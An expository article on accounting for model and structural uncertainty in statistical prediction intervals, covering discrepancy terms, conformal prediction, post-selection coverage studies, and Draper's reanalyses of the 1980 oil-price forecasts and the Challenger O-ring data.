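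Draper gives the example of measurements of the speed of light. Every 20 years or so, physicists accepted a new value that was inconsistent with the earlier error bands, because those bands left out bias. Adding a term for bias improves calibration, but the term can't capture a bias that all the laboratories share.

Many analysts add the bias term only if a statistical test shows that the studies differ. Draper argues against this, citing research in which such test-first methods were less accurate and less well calibrated than random-effects methods. Estimating the spread of biases in every case avoids an abrupt switch between omitting the bias term and including it.

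Expanding a model can also add too much uncertainty. Andrew Grieve gave the example of a crossover trial, in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. If the first treatment has no lingering effect, the design is efficient because it compares each patient with themselves. If the analyst adds an unknown lingering effect with a vague prior, the comparison relies on differences between patients. By Grieve's formulas, when a patient's two results have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimated treatment effect becomes ten times larger. An analyst with good reason to expect no lingering effect should build that expectation into the prior, or give a lingering effect of exactly zero its own probability.

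Another form of expansion lets a parameter drift over time. In *A Numerical Study of Accounting for Structural Error and Uncertainty*, Lin and Beck (2011) simulated a wastewater reactor in which microbes feed on a substrate. They forecast concentrations in the reactor with a simplified model that treated a varying rate as constant. When they replaced the constant with a rate that followed a seasonal cycle plus random drift, the 95% band contained nearly all the true concentrations and was narrower than the bands from the three other methods tested. But future conditions in this test followed the same cycle as the past, which suits a method that estimates the cycle from past data.

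### Model discrepancy

Scientists often forecast with a simulator, a computer program that represents a physical process. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that the analyst should add an explicit term for the simulator's error. In a simplified form, their equation is

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the simulator's output for inputs x and parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy is the gap between the simulator and reality that would remain even with the best parameter values. The analyst usually models it as an unknown smooth curve, so that similar inputs have similar discrepancies, and estimates it together with θ. The prediction interval then reflects uncertainty about all three terms.

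The simulator output and the discrepancy are hard to separate because the data reflect only their sum. For almost any value of θ, some curve δ makes up the difference. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed the consequences in 2014 with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. In the simulator, work equals θ times effort, but the machine itself loses some output to friction.

Suppose the machine's true efficiency θ is 0.65 and its output at effort x is 0.65x / (1 + x/20). If an analyst fits the simulator to data from efforts between 0 and 4 without a discrepancy term, the estimate of θ settles near 0.57. More data make the analyst more certain of this wrong value. With a discrepancy term, the data are consistent with 0.57 and a small discrepancy, but also with 0.65 and a larger one. A prior that favours small discrepancies therefore pulls the estimate towards 0.57.

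Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that the discrepancy term corrected predictions within the range of the data, where only the sum of the model output and the discrepancy matters. To recover the true efficiency, they also needed realistic prior information about the discrepancy, such as that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a larger loss as effort rises. Predictions beyond the data also depend on separating the model output from the discrepancy. At an effort of 20, the real machine produces 6.5 units of work, while the line fitted without a discrepancy predicts 11.3. The usual discrepancy model does little to correct this error, because its estimate returns towards its prior average, often zero, as the real discrepancy grows.

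A cruder approach adds a fixed margin based on how badly the model fitted past data. When Lin and Beck tried this on their simulated reactor, the 95% prediction intervals missed the two highest peaks in substrate concentration. The simplified model was least reliable at high concentrations, but the margin was the same everywhere.

### Intervals from past forecast errors

An analyst can also measure how wrong a model's forecasts have been, without identifying the reasons. W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman introduced this method in 1971. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, set out the conditions under which it works. Its steps are:

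1. Choose a window of fixed length, such as 30 months, and fit the model to the first 30 months of the record.
2. Forecast the required number of months ahead, and record the error, which is the outcome minus the forecast.
3. Move the window forward by one month and repeat until the record runs out.
4. Add suitable percentiles of these errors to the current forecast. For an 80% interval, these are the 10th and 90th percentiles.

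A 120-month record with a 30-month window gives 90 errors for forecasts one month ahead. Suppose 10% of them are below −4 and 10% are above 12. If the current forecast is 100, the 80% interval runs from 96 to 112. The interval extends further above the forecast than below it because the model has usually forecast too low, so the method corrects for bias as well as widening the range.

A prediction interval can be built from a model's past forecast errors, each of which combines noise, parameter error and any fault in the model's structure. In one simulation, Lee and Scholtes added a constant bias of one standard deviation of the noise to a model's forecasts. The usual 80% interval contained only 59% of outcomes one step ahead, while the interval built from past errors contained 79%. The same method works for forecasts that rest partly on human judgement, which have no formula for calculating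 an interval.

The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, rather than that the model is correct. Lee and Scholtes prove that coverage becomes correct in long records if the process is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and a single long record is representative of that behaviour. The fixed window matters because, if the analyst used all the data available at each date, the early errors would come from models fitted to much shorter records than today's and would no longer be typical of future errors.

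The intervals also reflect average conditions, so they are as wide in a calm month as in a turbulent one unless the analyst adjusts them. The method requires a long record compared with the forecast horizon. Lee and Scholtes found it fairly reliable for up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations. With 30 years of annual data and a ten-year window, a forecaster looking ten years ahead would have only 11 errors. Those forecasts would overlap so heavily that one unusual decade could affect most of them.

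### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also builds intervals from a model's errors, but it can guarantee coverage with a finite amount of data. In the simplest version, the analyst fits the model to part of the data and uses it to forecast the rest. If this gives 99 errors, a 90% interval extends above and below the new forecast by the 90th smallest absolute error.

This relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations carries no information. If the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the model to be correct. A bad model's intervals still have valid coverage, but they are wide because its errors are large.

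The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all cases. Suppose one house in ten is unusual. Prediction intervals could contain the prices of 95% of ordinary houses but only 45% of unusual ones, and still have 90% coverage overall.

Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, applied the idea to forecasts that combine several models, all of which may be wrong. Their basic method uses all the data for both fitting and checking:

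1. Choose a possible value for the unknown outcome and add it to the data as if someone had observed it.
2. Refit every model and recompute the weights using the enlarged data set.
3. Compute the combined forecast's error for every case, including the invented one.
4. Find the share of all the errors that are at least as large as the error for the invented case, counting that error itself.
5. Keep the value if this share is above 10%, for a 90% interval.
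6. Repeat for other possible values. The values kept form the interval.

With exchangeable data, the coverage of a 90% interval is at least 90%. If the errors vary continuously, it is also at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1), so with 99 past cases it lies between 90% and 91%. These bounds hold for any number of models and any weighting rule, provided that reordering the data doesn't change the estimates or weights. They hold even if BIC weights are concentrated on one wrong model, because the errors reflect how badly that model predicts. Qu and colleagues tested 16 models, all of them wrong, on simulated samples of 150 observations and found coverage close to the stated level.

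Time series are rarely exchangeable, since order usually matters. For such data, Qu and colleagues prove only that coverage approaches the stated level as the record grows, assuming a stationary process and stable combined forecasts. They also offer a version that divides each error by an estimate of how variable conditions were at the time, which widens intervals in volatile periods.

Other researchers have adapted conformal prediction to data that drift. Qu and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues for cases where the mix of inputs changes but their relationship to the outcome does not. If a model trained mostly on small houses has to price more large ones, for example, the method gives more weight to past errors from large houses. The analyst must know how much the mix has changed. A 2023 method by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues allows for broader changes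 by weighting past cases unequally, such as by counting recent errors more. It limits how far coverage can fall for a given amount of drift, but the analyst has to choose the weights. Qu and colleagues left extending both methods to averaged models for later work.

Reweighting cannot supply errors from conditions that never occurred. The shuttle had never flown in weather as cold as the forecast for Challenger's launch, so its past launches were not exchangeable with that one. The simplest conformal interval also does not widen as models increasingly disagree. For the shop, it would be as wide on day 26 as on day 100, when the flat and trend forecasts are about 35 units apart.

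### Possibilities on no list

In model averaging, a structure that nobody listed keeps a weight of zero whatever the data, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule. Draper quotes Leonard Savage's advice that a model should be "as big as a house". When Lin and Beck averaged two wrong models of their simulated reactor, the 95% band missed the highest peak in the substrate. The band contained the peak once they added the true model, but a forecaster outside a simulation can't do that.

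Draper sees no general way to reserve some probability for "other", meaning possibilities the forecaster has not specified. To allow for the 1973 oil embargo several years in advance, for example, a forecaster would have had to choose both a probability for such an event and a range of oil prices.

The size of the reserve and how it is split between high and low outcomes can both matter a great deal. Suppose the listed models together give a bell curve, and an analyst wants a 90% interval with a 5% chance of an outcome beyond each end. If the analyst reserves 2% for unlisted events that would all put the outcome far above the range, the upper end moves about 14% further from the centre. With 4%, it moves about 40% further. With 5%, the unlisted events use up the whole allowance for high outcomes, and the listed models no longer determine the upper end. But if the analyst splits a 4% reserve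 equally between very high and very low outcomes, each end moves only about 13% further out.

Past forecasts give some guidance on how much probability to reserve for outcomes far outside the interval. If 4% of past outcomes fell far outside a forecaster's intervals, reserving 4% is more defensible than reserving nothing. Past forecasts give less guidance on where to place that probability, because the next surprise may have a different cause and push the outcome in the other direction.

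Intervals based on past errors need no list of models, but they can also leave out possibilities, because the record may not include rare events. If a disruptive event has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any month, a record of 90 months has about a 64% chance of containing none. This omission hardly matters for a 90% interval one month ahead. It matters much more when estimating the chance of a disaster from the same errors, or when forecasting several years ahead, because the event is more likely to have happened by then.

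John Pratt, also discussing Draper's paper, worried about analysts who acknowledge some of the real uncertainty but much less than all of it. Draper relies on advice from George Barnard, who argued that a decision-maker has to act as if the list of models were complete while watching for evidence that it isn't. Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng proposed looking for that evidence by comparing the data with the enlarged model's predictions. Such checks can expose a bad model before anyone has thought of a better one. Spiegelhalter described a health authority's projection of the gonorrhoea rate per 100,000 people, with a central estimate of about −12 and a range from about −28 to 3. Any reader could see that the model was wrong, because a disease rate can't be negative.

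## Simulations in which the true process is known

When the intervals for a real series contain too few outcomes, the cause may be a badly chosen model, a few outliers or a change in the process after the forecast. In a simulation, the analyst generates the data, so the process changes only if the analyst changes it. The analyst can then compute one interval using the true structure with estimated parameters, called the oracle interval, and another using a structure chosen by searching the same data. If the oracle interval has the right coverage and the other contains too few outcomes, the search caused the shortfall. The analyst can also repeat the comparison thousands of times, whereas a real series has only one history.

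### Fitting models to pure noise

Draper describes a 1991 study in which Adams generated outcomes unrelated to any of the explanatory variables. Adams varied the sample size from 10 to 70 and the number of variables from 5 to 30, then applied 114 strategies for building a regression. The strategies used different combinations of four common steps: dropping outliers, selecting variables, transforming the explanatory variables and transforming the outcome.

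For each final model, Adams computed the usual p-value, which is the chance of a fit at least as good if the variables have no effect. The variables in fact had no effect, so the p-values should have averaged 0.5. The average was below 0.01 for every strategy that selected variables, and well below 0.001 for the most opportunistic one.

Adams did not measure interval coverage, but a regression that appears to explain noise also leaves errors that are too small, which narrows its intervals.

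### Selecting variables

Hong, Kuffner and Martin (2017), in *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments*, proved that this shrinkage can occur with criteria such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which resembles BIC but has a penalty of 2k instead of k ln n, and so usually admits more variables. Suppose the selected model contains every relevant variable plus some irrelevant ones. If the sample is large compared with the number of variables, the model's estimate of the noise will be smaller than the estimate from the relevant variables alone, because an irrelevant variable is admitted only when it happens to reduce the errors by enough to outweigh the penalty.

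One simulation generated 1,000 data sets of 50 cases, with three relevant variables and seven irrelevant ones. AIC kept all three relevant variables every time. When it also kept irrelevant ones, the noise estimate from the oracle model, which uses only the relevant variables, was on average 6% larger than the selected model's. The 95% confidence interval for the average outcome contained the true value only about 86% of the time.

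The smaller noise estimate explains little of that gap, since an interval 6% too short would still have about 94% coverage. Most of the gap comes from the coefficients. AIC keeps an irrelevant variable only if its estimated coefficient is at least about 1.4 standard errors from zero. Since the true coefficient is zero, the estimate for every irrelevant variable that AIC keeps has an unusually large error, which the standard formula doesn't allow for. This affects a prediction interval less because most of its width reflects the noise in a single outcome.

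Hong, Kuffner and Martin (2018), in *On Prediction of Future Insurance Claims When the Model Is Uncertain*, tested prediction intervals directly, again with 50 cases and three relevant variables out of ten. After selection by AIC, the 95% intervals were slightly shorter than the oracle's, and their coverage was only a few percentage points too low. A correction based on resampling the data did slightly worse. Using all ten variables gave the right coverage, with intervals up to 10% longer than the oracle's. Hong and colleagues therefore advise actuaries who need valid prediction intervals not to select variables, noting that prediction errors can threaten an insurer's solvency. An analyst with more variables than cases can't follow this advice.

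The problem is larger when there are more variables to search. Dustin and Clarke (2023), in *Post-model-selection prediction for GLM's*, used 25 candidate variables, four of them relevant. The table gives the coverage and average width of their 95% intervals. The first four rows use AIC.

| Interval | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 88%, width 3.6 | 91%, width 3.6 | 92%, width 3.7 |
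| Widened by cross-validation | 98%, width 5.5 | 93%, width 4.1 | 93%, width 4.0 |
| Bootstrap | 99%, width 8.8 | 92%, width 3.8 | 91%, width 3.6 |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 100%, width 14.2 | 95%, width 4.4 | 93%, width 4.0 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 89%, width 4.0 | 93%, width 3.7 | 92%, width 3.7 |

With 50 cases, an analyst who knew the four relevant variables could have achieved 95% coverage with an interval about 3.9 wide. The usual interval is about 8% narrower, which by itself would reduce coverage to about 93%. The rest of the shortfall must come from less accurate forecasts. Less accurate forecasts must also explain the shortfall for model averaging, whose interval was about as wide as that analyst's but missed twice as many outcomes as it should have.

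With 50 cases, the corrected intervals were too wide. Cross-validation repeatedly withholds part of the data and finds how much wider the intervals must be to contain 95% of the withheld outcomes. This correction made the intervals about 40% wider than necessary, and the two bootstrap methods made them far wider still. With 200 cases, all five intervals performed about equally well. Each coverage figure comes from 500 new observations, so differences of one or two percentage points may be chance.

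Dustin and Clarke also predicted the number of successes in 30 trials. With 50 cases, the usual interval after AIC selection had 83% coverage. The smoothed bootstrap had 100% coverage, but its average width was 28 on a scale from 0 to 30. They also tested what they say is a common shortcut, reporting a confidence interval for the expected number of successes as if it were a prediction interval. Its coverage was 51% with 50 cases and 37% with 200, because confidence intervals shrink as data accumulate.

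Coverage shortfalls can be much larger for confidence intervals on the coefficients. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) tested 90% intervals in models of survival times, after an automatic method had chosen the variables. Coverage was below 80% in 29 of 32 settings. Methods that repeated the selection on each resampled data set fell below 80% in at most one setting, though their intervals were wider. The shortfall also depends on how easy the relevant variables are to find. In the simulations in *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), coverage of 90% intervals was well below 90% when the true effects were weak, but very close to 90% when the effects were strong enough that the search almost always found the relevant variables.

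### Choosing a time-series model

ARIMA models predict a series from its recent values and recent shocks. Three whole numbers, called orders, fix a model's structure: how many past values it uses, how many past shocks it uses, and how many times the analyst differences the series, meaning replaces it with its period-to-period changes.

In *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope*, Peter Ellis simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations, with all three orders equal to one. He fitted models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last 10, either supplying the true orders or letting a standard algorithm choose them. With the true orders, coverage of the 80% and 95% intervals was just below nominal. When the algorithm chose the orders, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap grew with each step ahead.

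Ellis suspects that the main cause is the wrong amount of differencing. If the algorithm applies none, it treats a wandering series as one that returns to a fixed level. The interval soon stops widening, while the forecast errors keep growing.

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) reported more mixed results from a broader simulation. They generated 7,200 series from nine processes, with 24 to 200 observations each, and forecast the next 12 values. For three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, forecast errors were 10% to 14% larger when an algorithm chose the ARIMA orders than when the orders were known.

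Ebrahim and colleagues had predicted that the 80% intervals would contain too few outcomes. Averaged over the nine processes, intervals from the standard statistical methods contained less than 80% of outcomes with 24 observations, but at least 80% with 96 or more. Automatic ARIMA's average coverage over the whole experiment was 79.4%.

That average is close to 80% partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For a given process and series length, automatic ARIMA's coverage was too high or too low by an average of 6.6 percentage points. When Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with forecasts up to 48 steps ahead, automatic ARIMA's coverage was 76% over the first 12 steps and 72% over steps 25 to 48. This fits Ellis's finding that intervals do worse at longer horizons.

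### When a search does little harm

Leeb (2009), in *Conditional Predictive Inference Post Model Selection*, proved that an interval computed after a search can have nearly correct coverage. The procedure is:

1. Fit each candidate regression by least squares. For a model with k coefficients and n cases, estimate the noise variance as the sum of squared errors divided by n − k.
2. Multiply the result by n/(n + 1 − k), to allow for errors in the estimated coefficients.
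3. Choose the model with the smallest value.
4. For a 95% interval, take that model's forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that value.

Leeb uses this criterion because AIC and BIC can be badly wrong for models whose number of coefficients is a large fraction of the number of cases.

The proof assumes that the noise and the explanatory variables jointly follow a normal distribution, and that future cases come from the same population as the sample. It allows any number of relevant variables, and the true model needn't be on the list. Suppose there are M candidate models and the largest has K coefficients. For any ε up to about 0.69, coverage is then within 1/√n + ε of the nominal level, except with a probability of at most

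7 exp[ln M − ((n − K)/2) × ε²/(ε + 2)]

This formula is useful only if n − K is large compared with ln M. For every combination of ten variables and a sample of 50, as in the simulations by Hong and colleagues, it gives a number above one and so guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing with 95% probability that coverage is within six percentage points would require about 17,700 cases. Hong and colleagues also objected that, with few variables, the result requires unrealistically large samples.

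However, the procedure can work much better than the formula guarantees. Leeb simulated 2,000 cases with 1,000 variables in 50 blocks, which gives more than 10¹⁵ possible models, and searched stepwise for a good one. The formula guarantees only that coverage will be within about 46 percentage points of the nominal 95%. Over 100 repetitions, median coverage was 94.9% when a few blocks of variables had most of the effect and 94.2% when the effects were spread widely. The lowest value was 92.4%.

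Leeb's theorem is therefore consistent with the shortfalls in the other studies, which used smaller samples and different criteria. Leeb also notes that, with a fixed number of variables, all sensible selection methods predict about equally well once the sample is large enough for noise in the new outcome to account for most of the error. Dustin and Clarke's results follow this pattern, as the usual interval's coverage rose from 88% to 92% when the sample grew from 50 to 200.

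The normality assumption also makes structural mistakes less harmful. If a model omits a relevant variable, the outcome still has a straight-line relationship with the remaining variables, and the omitted effect becomes part of the normally distributed noise. This noise makes the model's errors larger, so the interval widens and keeps its coverage despite the loss of precision. The assumptions rule out cases like the straight line and the exponential curve that agree for ten years and then diverge, because year 100 does not come from the same population as the first ten years.

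### When the true process is not on the list

In most of these simulations, the true structure was one of the candidates and the process continued unchanged. The simulations therefore test only part of the uncertainty about model choice, and leave out changes in the past pattern and errors in scenario inputs. Ellis expects results on real data to be generally worse for this reason. The relevant effects were also often easy to find. In the experiment behind the table, each relevant coefficient was more than four times the standard deviation of the noise, so the results mainly reflect the harm from including irrelevant variables.

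Failures can be harder to correct when the fitted model excludes the true structure. *Position* (2025), a paper on Bayesian uncertainty, left a relevant variable out of the fitted model. When the omitted variable's coefficient was 1, the ordinary 90% prediction intervals missed their target coverage, but recalibrated intervals reached it. When the coefficient was 3, neither reached it, although the recalibrated intervals came closer. The model gave so little probability to the region where the outcomes fell that numerical precision limited the recalibration.

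Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, studied Gaussian process regression, which estimates a curve from scattered readings. The analyst has to assume how smooth the curve is, and a wrong assumption makes the stated variance too small. Rivera showed that if the assumed and true processes differ enough, the extra error doesn't shrink to zero as the data accumulate. A corrected variance substantially improved coverage when the smoothness assumption was wrong, but could make intervals too wide when it was right.

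A wrong model can also produce intervals that are too wide. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated one process that jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise 70% of the way through the data. None of the standard methods included such a jump, so it greatly increased their estimates of the noise. Their 80% intervals contained between 97% and nearly 100% of outcomes. The intervals from TimesFM-3, a Google neural network trained on many other series, were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of outcomes.

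Ebrahim and colleagues placed the jump in the past because no method can forecast one that hasn't happened yet. If the series had been calm until the forecast date and jumped just afterwards, the same methods would have given narrow intervals that missed almost every outcome.

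## Two forecasts recomputed: the 1986 oil price and the Challenger launch

Draper tested his argument on two forecasts that had already gone wrong. In 1980, a group of energy experts forecast oil prices for 1986 that turned out far too high. In January 1986, engineers and managers had to judge whether the space shuttle Challenger could launch safely in freezing weather. Adding structural uncertainty widened the interval in both cases, but the wider oil interval still missed the actual price, and the wider shuttle interval supported the same decision as the narrow one.

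### The oil price seen from 1980

The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran 10 econometric models under 12 scenarios, which set inputs such as supply, demand and economic growth. The forum called the reference scenario a "plausible median case". Its summary report warned readers not to treat the results under that scenario as a forecast, but still focused on them and concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would.

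Draper gave the 10 models equal weight under the reference scenario. Their average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with a 90% interval from about $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these, so the forum's warning seems to have had little effect.

The $27 to $51 interval is Draper's reconstruction from the spread of the models' forecasts. It isn't a single-model interval, because it already includes disagreement among 10 models. What it leaves out is the other 11 scenarios and the ordinary forecast error of each model. Draper added both:

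1. He gave the reference scenario a weight of 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04, with less weight for scenarios that needed more unusual conditions at once.
2. Within each scenario, he kept equal weights on the 10 models.
3. He assumed that each model's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25% of its forecast. The forum had not tried to estimate this noise.

He then simulated 100,000 prices. Their mean was about $46 and their median $39, with 5% of prices below $20 and 5% above $92. In Draper's "model uncertainty audit", about 40% of the variance of 895 came from differences between scenarios (354), 40% from differences between models within a scenario (363) and 20% from noise (178). The reference interval had included only the spread between models under one scenario.

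Dustin and Clarke repeated these figures in 2024 but could not recompute them, because they had neither the data nor the model details. But Draper published the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts under each scenario, which is enough to check the arithmetic. The three recomputed parts are within one or two squared dollars of his figures.

### Where the extra width came from

Draper concluded that a price of $13 was unlikely under the new distribution but "by no means out of the question". He noted that the distribution's density at $13 was about 1/18 of its peak, and that $13 was only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean. He also concluded that decision-makers who had seen this distribution would have hedged much more.

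The second figure is misleading because very high prices inflate the standard deviation. In a bell curve, about one outcome in seven falls that far below the mean. But the 1% point of Draper's distribution is about $14, so the actual price was in its lowest 1%. The distribution was still an improvement on the reference interval, which implies a chance of less than 0.1% for a price that low.

Most of the widening was in the wrong direction, with the lower end of the interval moving down by $7 and the upper end moving up by $41. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations shows that the scenarios contributed almost nothing to the downward move. The middle row of the table keeps only the reference scenario and adds Draper's 25% noise.

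| Uncertainty included | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models under the reference scenario | $39 | $27 to $51 |
| The same models, plus noise | $39 | about $20 to $61 |
| All scenarios and models, plus noise | $46 | $20 to $92 |

Noise alone brings the lower end down to about $20. Adding the other 11 scenarios raises the upper end by about $31 and leaves the lower end unchanged.

Two scenarios with a combined weight of only 8% account for about two thirds of the total variance. Both assumed a large, sudden drop in the production capacity of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and their average forecasts for 1986 were $82 and $121. Without these two scenarios, the variance would be about 300 and the mean about $41.

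An investor in costly new oil fields stood to lose if prices fell. The recomputed distribution had a higher average price and a much greater chance of a very high price, but also a somewhat greater chance of a low one. Whether it would have made the investor more cautious depends on how they weighed the possible gains against the possible losses. A buyer worried about expensive oil would have had a much clearer reason to hedge, although the high prices they feared did not occur.

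Draper wrote that the forum's optimistic scenario, which combined lower demand, a technological breakthrough and more OPEC capacity, was "rather like what actually occurred". But the average forecast for 1986 under this scenario was $29, more than twice the actual price. Even if a forecaster in 1980 had known that this scenario would come true, Draper's method would have put the chance of a price of $13 or less at only about 2%.

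Draper chose the weights by judgement and reported that other choices, with between 0.20 and 0.49 on the reference scenario, gave similar results. But every set he listed gave the two scenarios with an OPEC cut a combined weight of at least 0.06, and changing the weights can't add a low-price scenario that the forum never ran. He also chose the noise level by judgement. He considered standard deviations from 5% to 30% of the forecast, and over that range noise's share of the variance rises from about 1% to 26%. The audit's 20% for noise is therefore based on an assumption rather than a record of the models' errors.

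Huntington (1994), in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, examined why forecasts made in 1980 failed. Assumptions about economic growth and about oil supply outside OPEC explained most of the error up to 1986. After that, mistakes in how the models adjusted demand to prices also became a serious problem. This supports Draper's view that scenario inputs needed a separate layer, but none of the 12 scenario labels in his table explicitly mentions more oil from outside OPEC.

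The scenario writers also seem to have shared a belief about the direction of prices. According to a newsletter of the International Association for Energy Economics (IAEE), the vast majority of experts in 1980 thought oil prices would never decline. If so, consulting more of them would have produced more disagreement about how much prices would rise, and an interval that extended further above the central forecast than below it.

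Two alternatives might have worked better. Draper pointed out that a forecaster could update the scenario weights as each year's price became known, which would have moved weight from the reference scenario towards the optimistic one before 1986. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Aart de Vos preferred time-series models in which the price or the parameters drift. Their intervals widen as the forecast horizon lengthens, so they would have allowed for a large fall without anyone having to describe its cause.

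### O-ring erosion at 31°F

Challenger exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986. Investigators found that one of the six field joints in its two booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint, and each ring could erode or let hot gas blow past. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, just below freezing, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F.

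In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a risk analysis that used only data available the night before the launch. As one step, they estimated the probability that the primary O-ring in a given joint would erode at 31°F. They considered several models and chose a logistic regression, which relates that probability to temperature with an S-shaped curve. It gave a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. This interval is closer to a confidence interval than to a prediction interval because it concerns an unknown probability.

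Draper thought the interval too narrow for such a long extrapolation. He calculated that it implied as much information as about three direct observations of a joint at 31°F would provide, though there were none. He replaced the single curve with six structures and gave them equal prior probabilities. Three used temperature alone but with different S-shaped curves (logit, probit and complementary log-log). A fourth added the pressure used to test the joint for leaks, a fifth added the square of temperature, and the sixth assumed that temperature had no effect.

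The last column of the table shows how much each structure contributes to the total variance, calculated from Draper's published weights, means and variances.

| Structure | Weight after the data | Mean erosion probability at 31°F | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.282 | 0.97 | 11% |
| Logit | 0.286 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Probit | 0.300 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Logit with pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 | 4% |
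| Logit with temperature squared | 0.063 | 0.54 | 43% |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.05 | 7% |

The five structures with a temperature effect give nearly the same results at the temperatures of past flights, but their means at 31°F range from 0.54 to 0.97. The combined 90% interval is 0.33 to 1, and the combined variance is 0.047, about twice the variance under the logit curve alone. Differences between structures account for 29% of the combined variance. The combined mean is still 0.88.

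The structure with a temperature-squared term has a weight of only 6% but contributes more than two fifths of the variance. It allows the risk to fall again in very cold weather. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) quotes engineering tests that point the other way, in which an O-ring kept contact with the joint at 100°F but failed to regain it at 50°F. If an analyst drops the squared term for this reason and rescales the other weights, the variance falls to about 0.028, the same as Dalal and colleagues had with their single curve. The argument for a much wider interval here therefore depends heavily on one doubtful structure.

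The interval also widens only towards lower risk, since its upper end was already at 1. The recomputation may still raise the expected risk of disaster. Peter Donnelly pointed out in the discussion that, if erosion and blow-by in the two O-rings are independent, the expected probability of losing at least one joint rises with uncertainty about primary erosion, even when the mean erosion probability is unchanged. But Draper acknowledged that Dalal and colleagues had already found the risk unacceptable, and that his analysis only reinforced their conclusion.

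For this reason, it's hard to accept Chaudhuri and colleagues' claim that the decision-makers' statistical error was to choose a single model from a list. Three of the single models in Draper's table use temperature alone, and each puts the mean erosion probability at 0.85 or higher. The dangerous choice was the structure with no temperature effect, which some people involved in the launch decision favoured. It pools all 138 joints from past flights, which gives a very narrow interval, from about 0.02 to 0.09. Averaging would have protected someone who started from that structure, because the data reduced its weight from one in six to one in 200. Replacing it with a structure that fitted the data better would also have protected them.

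### Other analyses of the shuttle data

Michael Lavine had already shown in 1991 that every erosion probability from 0.33 to 1 at 31°F fits the flight data equally well, assuming only that joints erode independently and that erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls. This range matches Draper's 90% interval, but Lavine attached no probability to it and reached it without choosing a curve or a set of weights. John Pratt thought a glance at the plotted data was enough to show that the probability was at least about 10% if cold doesn't reduce erosion, and that one could learn almost nothing more from the data.

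Murray Aitkin used only the three curves based on temperature alone, excluding the squared term because it could make the risk fall in colder weather. For each possible erosion probability at 31°F, he measured how well each curve could fit the past flights if it had to pass through that value. His average over the three curves was much more spread out than the result for the logit curve. He was puzzled by how strongly Draper's analysis favoured a probability of 1. Draper replied that Aitkin's method used the data twice, but took the results as further evidence of substantial uncertainty about the model. The two methods evidently give different estimates of how much of that uncertainty remains without the squared term.

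Later recomputations disagree even more about how much of the variance is structural.

| Analysis | Structures | Variance | Within structures | Between structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper | 6 | 0.047 | 71% | 29% |
| Dustin and Clarke | 24 | 0.116 | 13% | 87% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 45 | 0.095 | 76% | 24% |

Dustin and Clarke combined three curves with eight sets of explanatory variables, and almost all of the between-structure variance came from the choice of variables. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022), an earlier version of the analysis, attributed 86% of the total variance to that choice. Their average erosion probability must also have been lower than Draper's, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.88 can't have a variance above 0.106. They do not emphasise this difference.

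The 2026 analysis shares two of its three authors with the 2024 one, yet it nearly reverses the split. It uses 15 sets of variables, leaves out one flight as an outlier, fixes the leak-test pressure at 200 pounds per square inch, and computes the result by a different method. Any of these changes could have contributed to the reversal, and the published figures don't separate their effects. All three sets of figures suggest that the choice among the S-shaped curves matters much less than the choice of variables. But an analysis of 23 flights can't support a broader statement such as "most of the uncertainty is structural".

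The prior on a model's parameters can matter as much as the list of models. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) reworks a 1996 analysis of the probability that at least one primary O-ring would fail during a launch. With a flat prior, the estimate at 31°F is 99%, with a 95% interval from 89% to 100%. With a prior meant to represent engineers' beliefs, centred on 80% at that temperature and given the weight of ten launches, the estimate is 87%, with an interval from 62% to 99%. The added information widened the interval because the flat prior had let the curve get close to 100% at a temperature far outside the data.

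### Choosing cases after the outcome

Andrew Ehrenberg asked Draper why he looked only at catastrophes, when science offers thousands of successful predictions. Anyone who selects forecasts that failed will find intervals that look too narrow, even if the forecasters were well calibrated overall. These two cases therefore can't show how often intervals fail or how much wider they typically need to be.

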